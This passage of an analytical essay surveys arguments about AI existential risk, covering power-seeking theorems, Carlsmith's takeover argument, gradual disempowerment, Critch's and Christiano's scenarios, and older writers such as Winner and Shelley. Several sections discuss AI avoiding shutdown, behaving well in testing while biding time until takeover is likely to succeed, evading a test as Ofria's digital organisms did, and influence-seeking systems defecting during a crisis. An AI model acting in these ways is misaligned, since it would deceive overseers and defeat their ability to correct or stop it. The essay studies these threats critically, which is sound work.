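Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to supply part of that argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They define an agent's power, roughly, as how well it could do on average across the goals it might have. Suppose, for example, that a machine has four possible futures. One is permanent shutdown, which follows if it allows people to switch it off. If it stays on, it can choose any of the other three. Only the final outcome counts toward its goal, which assigns the four futures values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order.

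The four futures can be ranked in 24 possible orders. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them and one of the other futures comes first in 18, so three-quarters of the possible goals favour staying on. The machine also has more power if it stays on. If the value of each future is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average, while the best of the other three is worth 0.75.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the futures one action leads to include, after some relabelling, all the futures another action leads to, and the agent can reach each set only through its own action. Then at least as many ways of assigning values to futures favour the action with more options as favour the other. Shutdown leads to a single state that never changes, so these assignments usually favour avoiding it.

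Thorstad accepts the mathematics but questions what it shows about AI, because avoiding shutdown is not the same as taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that machines will go on to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce a machine's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

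Thorstad then uses this way of counting to argue against it. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that a machine can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland had nine states in the example above, there would be twelve futures, and three-quarters of the possible goals would favour going there. Developers could apparently make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. A defender will say that an intelligent machine would see that all nine states are much the same. Thorstad agrees, but then we can't use the number of states to judge how likely the machine is to avoid shutdown either.

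The most damaging objection is that the theorem counts possible goals but doesn't model how training selects among them. Someone who would help an old lady across the street and never rob her doesn't have those values by luck, even though swapping them would produce a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options creates many more ways to rank those options that would make someone a criminal, but it doesn't make this person any more likely to be one. Similarly, the number of possible wrong values is informative if training leaves a machine's values largely to chance, but hardly matters if training gets them roughly right. Using the theorem to support the power-seeking premise therefore assumes that alignment is difficult.

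### When more power is hard to define

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney looks for what is right in the idea of instrumental convergence. He assumes an agent that maximises its expected benefit and whose goals are entirely unknown. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probabilities for what happens. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers everything another does and something more, and is almost certain to choose it if it extends what the agent can do in every direction. Survival and free information both fit this pattern fairly well.

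Real choices usually close some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what an unknown agent will do. A four-outcome version of his proof shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. The table gives the best expected value that each of two agents could get from each position.

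| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please:** three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Hard to please:** one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad result, and the other wants a better chance at the one good result. Nobody can say which position an agent would choose unless they know which kind it is.

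The best reply in defense of instrumental convergence as a prediction, which Tarsney himself gives, is that this difficulty mostly disappears for absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, so for every agent of this kind it is at least as good as any other position, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The general claim is therefore of little use for predicting what a machine will do in a crowded world where no one can hope for that much power, but it is considerably more useful where one machine, or a group acting together, has a good chance of gaining it.

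The chance of success a machine needs before it tries to take over depends on how much it values the future it expects if it doesn't try. If it values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and the future it expects under human control at 0.9, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. If it values that future at 0.2, the chance only has to be above 20%. So a machine might behave well for years while its chances were poor, then seize power once they improved, without any change in its goals. In that case, good behaviour in weak machines would be poor evidence of how more powerful ones would behave.

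Thorstad could answer that picking up a billion-dollar cheque harms nobody, while taking over harms everyone, and a machine that cared about the harm wouldn't value success at 1. Tarsney doesn't dispute this. He leaves open how hard alignment is, and allows that machines might have values that make them avoid power. But Thorstad also asks for more than Carlsmith needs, because catastrophic goal pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents, while the power-seeking premise requires only that some deployed machines seek power on a large scale. A few badly trained machines might be enough, if they were capable enough and the rest didn't stop them. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power would be more than enough reason to worry.

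### Without machines that pursue goals

The takeover argument assumes that someone will build machines that plan toward objectives. Without such machines, there would be no APS systems to align or to seek power, so the power-seeking premise would have a probability of zero and the argument would fail.

Avoiding building such machines may be harder than expected. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's job with several separate programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, a third estimates whether a panel of human judges would find them ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. The combined system pursues the company's earnings even though no single program does.

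The kind of goals a machine has also matters. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument and adds, as a separate condition, that some AI systems will pursue goals consistently over long periods. Carlsmith's definition is looser, since a machine that plans only when someone gives it a task still meets it. But he relies on something like the stricter condition when he explains how a machine might deceive its developers. A machine has reason to behave well in testing so that it can misbehave once deployed only if its goals concern what happens later. A machine whose goals concerned only its present task might cheat on that task, but it would have little reason to wait for a later chance to misbehave.

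Carlsmith concedes that AI without power-seeking could do a lot of harm. He thinks the harm would stay below the existential scale, because such machines wouldn't try to keep whatever power they had, and people could notice the problem and correct it. This assumes that people who notice a problem can act together to correct it. Climate change, which Carlsmith uses as a comparison elsewhere in the report, gives less reason for confidence. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about global warming in the 1980s. Emissions were still an unsolved problem when he wrote, even though carbon dioxide can't act to stop people from reducing it.

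### Without a failure of collective steering

Suppose that machines can pursue goals and seek power, but that people can choose together what to build. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one." In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) treat this as one version of a wider argument, that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still stop. They have little confidence in the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists, such as pulling the plug, because it could have copied itself or become part of systems that people can't do without. Deciding whether to build it is a more promising checkpoint, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone able to build it holds back.

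The more developers there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back from deploying a dangerous machine. If two developers each independently have a 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one of them does is just under 10%. With ten developers it is 40%. Carlsmith adds that the less careful developers may also move faster, which would put pressure on the others to take less care. He doesn't think this is inevitable. Drug companies also gain by being first, but regulation and liability seem to have prevented a race to the bottom on drug safety.

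With collective steering, people would decline to build the machines until they knew how to make them safe, even if the incentives premise were true and the machines were useful. This would remove much of the risk, but people might still deploy a dangerous machine by mistake. Makers mostly correct visible faults, because those faults lose them money. Nobody buys a cleaning robot that kills cats, and the crashes of the 737 MAX cost Boeing about $20 billion directly. Carlsmith is more worried about machines that do well in every test but are still dangerous.

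In a simulation of evolution, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms multiplied, so he had the program measure each mutant in a separate test environment and delete any that copied themselves faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying there. When Ofria randomised the test to make it harder to recognise, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, which let some of them pass. The test failed even though the organisms had no plan to deceive anyone, and an agent that understood it could presumably evade it more effectively. A perfectly united humanity could be fooled in this way, so the takeover argument can hold without system-level autonomy.

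### The calls to slow down in 2026

How much people can steer AI together is partly a question of fact, and the evidence has changed. In 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Swoboda and colleagues note that no AI laboratory joined it. They infer that if companies couldn't agree to pause while AI's economic benefits were still limited, there is no good reason to expect restraint when the stakes are highest.

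Three years later, some of the people building AI were asking for limits. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and in-house evaluators at the leading laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. The laboratories would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

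This is roughly what one would expect from developers caught in a race, who have reason to want a rule that binds them all. It counts against Ellul's view that people inside a technical system lose any standard by which to object to it. The letter also suggests that few tools for steering the technology exist so far, since its signatories are asking governments to help create them.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. If he is right, the companies are using the government to hold back their rivals rather than being trapped themselves, and we can learn little from their appeals about whether anyone could slow down.

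One way to judge between these readings is to ask whom the plan would burden most. Testing and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its income than a large one, which supports Sacks, although the plan applies only to leading laboratories. The wait before a stronger model helps build its successor would most hold back whichever company was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. That part is harder to explain as self-interest, unless the company expects to fall behind. Sacks's charge also fits the employees less well than the executives, because employees gain much less from a rule that protects their employer from competition. Motives can also be mixed, since a company may be unable to slow down alone and still prefer the rules that suit it best.

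Even on the reading most favourable to Amodei, the calls don't establish system-level autonomy. A dispute between a chief executive and a presidential adviser is ordinary politics, and another administration might settle it the other way. If a law passed and the companies obeyed it, the incentives would remain but have less influence on events. Swoboda and colleagues' pessimism would be much better supported if every attempt failed under governments of different kinds than it is by one ignored letter.

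### How much of each sense the argument needs

The takeover argument depends throughout on a demanding form of artifact-level goal pursuit. A torpedo or a chess program pursues a goal, but a machine that takes over must also understand people and power, plan far enough ahead to use that understanding, and care too little about what happens to humanity. Present models provide evidence for the first two conditions. Thorstad's objections are strongest against the third, and neither the theorem nor Tarsney's results establish it, because both leave out how training shapes what a machine values.

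The takeover argument assumes much less about system-level autonomy. Ellul thought that technique as a whole had escaped everyone's control, while Carlsmith's argument requires only that some developers, at some point, deploy a dangerous machine that the others could not or did not stop. A mistake by a single developer could have the same result.

An agreement reached after deployment might not stop machines that were already running. Carlsmith expects people to contain many early failures, and notes that they have held back from human cloning and built fewer nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. But he also expects safer machines to cost more or do less, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage every time they tried to correct the problem. A few years of failed coordination over one technology could therefore be enough for a takeover, even in a society that steered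 all its others well.

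## Arguments for catastrophe without a power-seeking machine

Carlsmith expected AI that doesn't seek power to do less than existential harm, because people could notice the damage and correct it. Other writers have argued that people might notice and still fail to correct it. In their scenarios the danger comes mainly from competition, dependence and badly chosen measures of success.

Some of these scenarios still include machines that work against people. We can test how much each scenario depends on such machines by assuming that every AI is obedient, meaning that it does what its user wants, tells them the truth, and lets them correct it or switch it off. The user may be a person, a company or a government, and the AI has no duties to anyone else. Any remaining danger comes from what people and institutions do with machines that work as intended.

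### Goals that are easy to measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways for AI to go wrong in *What failure looks like* (2019). One arises because machine learning works by trial and error, which makes it most useful for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't use the same method to help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and companies can raise profits more easily than they can make customers better off.

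People would repair these measures for a while. Christiano expects that the repairs would eventually become too complicated for human reasoning. People would then hand them to machines too, and judge those machines by other simple measures. A country that slowed this shift to machines would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that something had gone wrong.

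The other half of the essay is closer to the takeover argument. Training may produce AI systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them more influence. During a war or another crisis, many of them might stop cooperating at once, and people would be unable to recover.

Obedient AI would prevent the crisis in that second scenario, since no machine would seek influence for itself. It would prevent only some of the harm in the first. Christiano imagines investors whose advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world, and an obedient adviser wouldn't do that. But a police chief who wants better figures could tell an obedient AI to discourage victims from complaining. The victims might have obedient AIs of their own, so even if every AI obeyed, the danger would depend on whether AI is more capable of hitting targets than of helping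 people understand what is happening to them.

### Companies that no longer need people

Andrew Critch, also an AI researcher, focuses less on the machines than on the process they take part in. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he imagines software that advises managers and turns out to be capable of nearly all their work, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they trade more and more with one another, and within a few years they have replaced their workers, paying them generously to leave.

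These companies sell people many cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do any harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they rely on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

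Critch then retells the story with changes, but it always ends the same way. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

Critch calls such a process robust because it continues when someone interferes with part of it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and anyone can be in front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. He thinks competition over AI may be similar, so reducing the pressure on every company could be easier than aligning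 or shutting down a particular one, and would do more good. He advises against treating the process as an agent.

Critch's version of the story requires disobedient machines, because the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" that training happened to produce and no owner chose. But the story can be changed to work with obedient ones. Suppose each automated chief executive obeys its board and meets the directors often to find out what they want. These meetings slow the company down, so a board that fears losing its market may tell the machine to stop asking, even if the machine warns that it will then make choices the directors dislike. Every board would prefer that all of them kept their meetings, but each gains by dropping its own, as in the race between two developers.

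Even then, the owners would be entitled to the proceeds, and they would need breathable air. Extinction would follow only if looking after people cost a company so much that less scrupulous rivals displaced it. The cost seems too small for that. Suppose that most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the difference on people. If all earn the same return, then by the time the others have grown 10,000-fold, it has grown about 6,900-fold, losing less than a third of its size relative to theirs.

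Supervision could be a far greater disadvantage. If a company that waits for human approval grows by 20% a year while its rivals grow by 30%, its size relative to theirs will be 45% of what it was at the start after ten years, and 9% after thirty. The repaired story therefore depends on how often a machine has to consult people to keep serving them. If it can run the company at full speed and ask the owners once a year how to spend the profits, they lose little by staying in charge. If important decisions come up every minute, they may have to choose between keeping control and staying in business.

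### Many small harms

Most writers on existential risk have imagined a single decisive event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts this decisive hypothesis with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The decisive hypothesis involves one superintelligent machine whose effects reach nearly everything and accelerate at once. In the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and the disruptions spread along particular connections and make one another worse.

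Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings have made it hard to trust any evidence, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate on repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

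This argument would hold almost unchanged even if all AI were obedient. People could order the attack, the fakes and the surveillance, and obedient machines would carry out those orders. The machines that make the crisis worse through errors do so because they are incompetent, not because they disobey. The argument requires only that people use AI widely, connect it to important systems and sometimes use it to cause harm.

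Kasirzadeh's argument is weaker on whether the collapse would be permanent. To the objection that earlier civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains why trouble spreads, but the world could still recover, as it did economically when world output passed its pre-pandemic level in 2021.

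In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. Kasirzadeh does allow for partial recoveries along the way. But when citizens in her account resist surveillance, governments respond by watching them more closely, and she gives no example of resistance that succeeds.

### Gradual disempowerment

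Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the most detailed case that obedient machines would not be enough. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any coordinated bid for power by AI. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large institutions, such as economies and governments, currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
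2. People keep them that way explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting, and implicitly, because institutions need their work and thought.
3. If institutions come to need people less, both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Institutions affect one another, so when one stops serving people, others may follow.
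6. If enough of them drift this way together, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The implicit influence is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, mostly acting out of self-interest, do the work of supplying it. The buyer can pay because somebody wants the buyer's work too. Kulveit and colleagues report that about 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) goes to pay for labour, a share that has changed little for over a century. Consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. The two figures overlap because the first describes who receives the country's income and the second what buyers spend it on. The American economy therefore consists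 mainly of people producing things for other people.

The state and culture have depended on people in comparable ways, as the table shows.

| | Explicit influence | Why the institution has needed people | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | Boycotts, strikes, choosing an employer | People do the work and spend the wages | Companies use AI instead, and households have a smaller share of income to spend |
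| **State** | Votes, protests, public consultations | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders | AI profits supply the taxes, and AI does the work of officials and police |
| **Culture** | Teaching, criticism, moderation of content | Ideas spread only through people, so ideas that ruin a community tend to disappear with it | AI creates, selects and passes on ideas, including harmful ones |

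Competition drives the replacement of humans in each case. A company that insists on human decisions is slower than its rivals, and a government that does so may fall behind other states. Expectations speed up the replacement, because people who think AI will soon do a job have less reason to train for it. Fewer people can then do the job well, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

The early stages might look like success. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it to workers. If it grows to 1,000 and workers' share falls to 10%, workers receive 100. They can buy more than before, but companies have much less reason to care what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Their paper includes a simplified model in which wages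 rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that might let a healthy institution correct a failing one can also spread harm. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Giving the state more power over speech to protect people from manipulative AI content would similarly weaken their position relative to the state.

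Most of this could still happen if every AI were obedient. Each company's AI would serve the company and each state's AI would serve the state, and companies and states would need people less. For this to happen, the machines must be good enough to replace people in nearly all important work, cheap enough to be worth using, and reliable enough for their owners to trust. Many would have to plan and pursue goals to do such jobs, but these could be exactly the goals their users gave them.

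If machines obey, however, it is harder to show that humanity as a whole would lose power, because somebody is giving the orders. A few owners and officials might keep enormous power while everyone else lost theirs. That could be terrible, and perhaps permanent, but some people would still be in control. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might lose power altogether because AI will do too much, too fast, for anyone to supervise. Their argument for total disempowerment therefore depends on the difficulty of supervision, as does the repaired version of Critch's story.

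Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch as putting an "additional 50% chance" on humanity gradually ceding control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The figure is his personal judgement, not a calculation from the steps of their argument.

### Objections and answers

The economist Tyler Cowen attacked the argument's starting point in *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, asking, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" But the argument assumes only that people influence their institutions, not that they steer them. No one controls the price in a town's bread market, yet bakers bake what residents like because residents can pay. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have taken part in atrocities, including genocide, but point out that even the worst regimes needed people to run them, which limited how long those regimes could neglect basic needs.

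*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI. It suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems, much as a passenger can get to the right city without flying the plane.

It is less clear that institutions serve people because they need people's work. Rich societies support children and pensioners, whose work hardly anyone needs. Defenders of the claim can reply that pensioners vote, that children have working parents, and that both live in states that depend on workers. No society has yet done without nearly everyone's labour. Kulveit and colleagues' closest example is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway has remained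 a democracy since it began producing oil in 1971. It was already a democracy and still taxes wages, so its example shows only that strong institutions can survive when a state becomes partly less dependent on its citizens.

To replace people, AI would have to do more than earlier machines, which took over particular tasks while workers moved to others. If people kept even a few essential jobs, they might keep a good deal of bargaining power, just as a small number of dockworkers can halt a country's trade. But people might begin to lose influence before AI replaces them. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, important work could gradually move away from what people value while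 people are still doing it.

Cowen also sees no reason to expect that AIs will collude against people. He writes that Chinese and American AIs are unlikely to cooperate much, and that any single person already has almost no power against a society united against them. People are safe because societies hardly ever unite like that. This is a good objection to some versions of the takeover argument, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require collusion. Someone without money will go without bread if each baker sells only to those who can pay, even if the bakers never conspire.

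Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer. He notes that people are copying DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, very cheaply, and expects a decentralised future with plenty of human owners. People who owned productive AI would still have money after losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues cite a comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a very strong position. But many aristocrats stayed rich. Their history suggests that owners can lose relative influence when an economy changes quickly, but gives little reason to expect them to starve. Cowen's future would also require ownership to spread, since many people today own little besides their homes, if that.

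Some AI safety researchers think that obedient AI would largely solve the problem, because it would warn its users. If a company's owners were about to lose control, their AI would tell them and suggest a better way to organise the company. Government leaders would get the same warning from their AI. Wanting to keep their own power would be reason enough for them to act, even if they weren't altruistic, and a handful of states could impose rules on most of the industry.

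One answer is that understanding a trap doesn't always help people escape it. In the race between two developers, an adviser could explain the payoffs perfectly to both, and each would still do better by going fast. A leader might also prefer an AI that promised victory now to one that recommended caution. But AI could also change the payoffs, for instance by letting each side check whether the other was keeping a promise. The outcome depends on whether AI improves people's ability to make and enforce agreements before it makes their consent unnecessary. Kulveit and colleagues recommend research on such tools, including AI delegates that represent people's interests and better ways for groups to bargain.

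Jedlička doubts that society would stay passive long enough for this to happen. He argues that people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it does, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could therefore cause political upheaval before the most powerful systems arrived, and redirect or reverse their development. He is right that scenarios should allow for this, and the calls in 2026 to slow AI development are an early example. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think a state with AI surveillance and AI police could stop protests before they grew, and that a country that restricted AI might lose out to those that didn't. Upheaval could also leave states competing, since frightened states may be the least willing to fall behind.

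Even if all this happened, people might disagree about whether it was a catastrophe. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* summarises three forms of disempowerment distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales. AI could actively exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they want, or take over the main role in deciding humanity's future. Only the first resembles a takeover. Someone living comfortably under the third might feel no loss, but Kulveit and colleagues would still count it as an enormous loss of potential, because humanity could no longer direct the world's resources to its own ends. Calling starvation a catastrophe requires no such value judgement, but arguing that it would happen requires much stronger assumptions, since even a very unequal economy could feed everyone with a tiny fraction of its output.

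### How competition could produce selfish machines

So far the test has assumed that AI would stay obedient. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, gives a reason to doubt this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Kulveit and colleagues summarise him as arguing that evolutionary pressures generally favour selfish species, probably including future AIs, and that this may lead to human extinction.

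Natural selection requires variation, some way for traits to carry over into later generations (not necessarily genes), and traits that affect how many successors a thing has. AI systems could meet all three conditions. Models differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and people copy the successful ones more. By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads an AI at the expense of others, regardless of the machine's own goals.

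Suppose 1% of AI agents in use win business by hiding their mistakes from customers. If their number grows by 50% a year while the number of honest agents grows by 20%, they will make up 47% of the total after twenty years. No developer has to intend this. The system-level failure comes first, because companies can't jointly refuse to use agents that win business. It then produces an artifact-level problem, as the market fills with machines that stay in use by deceiving people. Christiano expects something similar during training, with developers unknowingly keeping influence-seeking AI systems because those systems score well.

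The comparison with evolution has limits. Dogs are also a product of selection, and most are friendly because people chose which ones to breed. If customers could recognise dishonest agents and stopped buying them, competition would favour honesty. Hendrycks's argument is most worrying where buyers can't see the harm or where it falls on someone else. A company may be happy with an AI that deceives only the company's rivals. Such an AI is still obedient in the sense used here, but deception that developers reward in one setting might appear in others.

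If Hendrycks is right, a world of obedient machines might not last, even if engineers knew how to build them. Obedience is a disadvantage whenever it makes a machine slower or more scrupulous than its rivals, so people would have to keep accepting that disadvantage. A law that required every developer to meet the same standard would remove much of it, as the fine did in the race between two developers.

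### Ellul's system and one that can do without people

Gradual disempowerment resembles Ellul's account of technique. In both, people adopt efficient methods for sensible reasons, those who hold back lose out, and each remedy creates new dependence. Kulveit and colleagues draw on a more recent version of this idea from Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, who argues that economic and military competition can constrain a society's course even when each of its members is free to ignore competition for a while. They also cite research on states, which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory" under competition.

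The two accounts differ over whether the system depends on people. Ellul's system absorbs people as workers and customers. Because it depends on them, it also has to keep them amused and help those who can't cope. Ellul objected to this as a loss of freedom, but that dependence was also a reason to keep people alive and reasonably content. In gradual disempowerment, people might go on receiving comforts, perhaps better ones than before, but the economy and the state would no longer depend on them.

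This also changes what resistance can achieve. If Ellul was right, people have come to share the system's standards and so don't resist, but if they did, a general strike could still stop the factories. After gradual disempowerment, people might object strongly and find that a strike made no difference. Early in the process, an agreement among workers, voters and owners would be enough to change course, but later the only agreement that mattered might be one among the few people who still gave the machines orders.

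## What the older writers said about machines with purposes of their own

In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground while a Machine supplies their air, food and conversation. "If it could work without us, it would let us die," says Kuno, a young man who lives there. Read literally, his remark describes a machine that places no value on human life. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner reads the story as a picture of pathological dependence, in which a society has handed over its whole life to its equipment.

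### Winner's living machines

Winner reads most stories about living machines as stories about people who put their own skill and energy into a thing and then experience it as something foreign. He says that the strange life in such devices comes from these people, and that it is "the mistake of vulgar science fiction films" to suppose that it arises in the machine by itself. In Nathaniel Hawthorne's "The Artist of the Beautiful", an inventor makes a mechanical butterfly so perfect that it seems alive, and explains that it has absorbed his own being. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano*, engineers record a machinist's movements on tape, and the machinist is proud that they chose him, although he lost his job to the recording.

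Neil Postman, an American critic of technology, used the same image for the same purpose. Aberystwyth University's web page on technological autonomy quotes him as likening autonomous technique to "a robot that no longer obeys its master". Postman used the robot only as a comparison for methods that people keep using after forgetting what they were for.

Winner knew that some people spoke literally of machines with purposes of their own. He mentions that such ideas had reached debates about artificial intelligence, but immediately turns to Marx and the factory. He does answer one literal prediction, from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote that "the Tool we have invented is our successor" and that people should not regret it. Winner replies that proponents of such theories assume what they claim to discover, because they describe how forms of machinery evolve, treat human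 beings as mere carriers of the process, and then conclude that human beings hardly matter.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a law of evolution guarantees that machines will replace people, but it doesn't answer someone who assumes that engineers freely decide to build a machine and asks what it will do once it is running.

### Frankenstein and his second creature

Winner's fullest example is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). In the novel, Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs away. The creature is harmless at first. He learns to speak by eavesdropping on a family, teaches himself to read, and doesn't talk to his maker until more than two years later. He then asks for a place among human beings and threatens to kill Victor's friends if he doesn't get one. Winner complains that the films have almost nothing to do with the book. In the familiar film,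 the monster kills because of a faulty part, a criminal's brain that an assistant stole by mistake.

Winner thinks the creature has the better case. On his reading, the novel is about things that people have created "but not in a context of sufficient care". Victor put something powerful into the world, made no provision for it and tried to forget it. Winner argues that modern societies treat their inventions the same way, and that technology is an unfinished creation that its makers could still go back and look after.

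Another part of the plot fits this reading less well. Victor agrees to build the creature a companion, on condition that they live far from people. Halfway through the work, he realises that the companion might refuse to honour an agreement made before she existed, and that the pair might have children who would threaten the human race, so he tears her to pieces. Winner retells this episode and even remarks that she "would have a life of her own". But this time Victor is thinking ahead rather than being neglectful, and he can find no way to make sure of what a new mind will want. Developers who train a new AI model have a milder version of this problem, and looking after the model once it exists would not be enough to solve it.

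The creature also has most of the abilities an artifact would need to pursue its own goals. He knows what he wants, bargains for it, and changes his plans when Victor breaks the bargain. Winner's argument depends on these abilities, since he values the book partly because the creature can explain his own position. Winner still draws a lesson about a whole culture and its passive attitude to technology.

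### A program its makers cannot understand

Winner comes closest to the literal danger in a chapter on complexity, where he discusses blame. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps, claimed to have been a small cog in a vast system. Lieutenant William Calley's lawyers made a similar argument about his part in the My Lai massacre in Vietnam. Winner observes that both those nearest to a crime and those furthest from it can excuse themselves this way.

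Winner then turns to computer scientists who hoped to write programs that would behave creatively and in ways their makers couldn't understand. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had pointed out that a programmer may set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so deserves neither full credit nor full responsibility for the results. Minsky was thinking of programs that played draughts brilliantly, but Winner asks what would stop an incomprehensible program from "developing a lethal edge" and answers that the programmer certainly would not.

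Winner's question, which he asked in 1977, is literally about a program that might kill people. But a program can be lethal without pursuing a goal. One that controls a chemical plant might release poison because of an error that nobody understands, and an engineer could then easily switch it off. Winner worries that people can't foresee what the program will do. He doesn't ask whether it would resist someone who tried to correct it, and in the next paragraph he returns to the ethics of engineers.

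Minsky made the remark while criticising Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did. Samuel held that computers do only what people tell them to do. In 1960 he used this argument in the journal *Science* against Norbert Wiener, who had warned in the same journal that machines could pursue purposes people didn't want.

### Butler, Turing and Wiener

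The English writer Samuel Butler discussed such machines before Wiener did. In 1863, while he was a sheep farmer in New Zealand, a Christchurch newspaper published his letter "Darwin among the Machines." He suggested that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, and that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He wrote that engineers were already giving machines a power to regulate themselves, which would one day do for them what intellect had done for human beings. He proposed that people destroy every machine at once. If that was already impossible, he added, then people's servitude to machines had begun.

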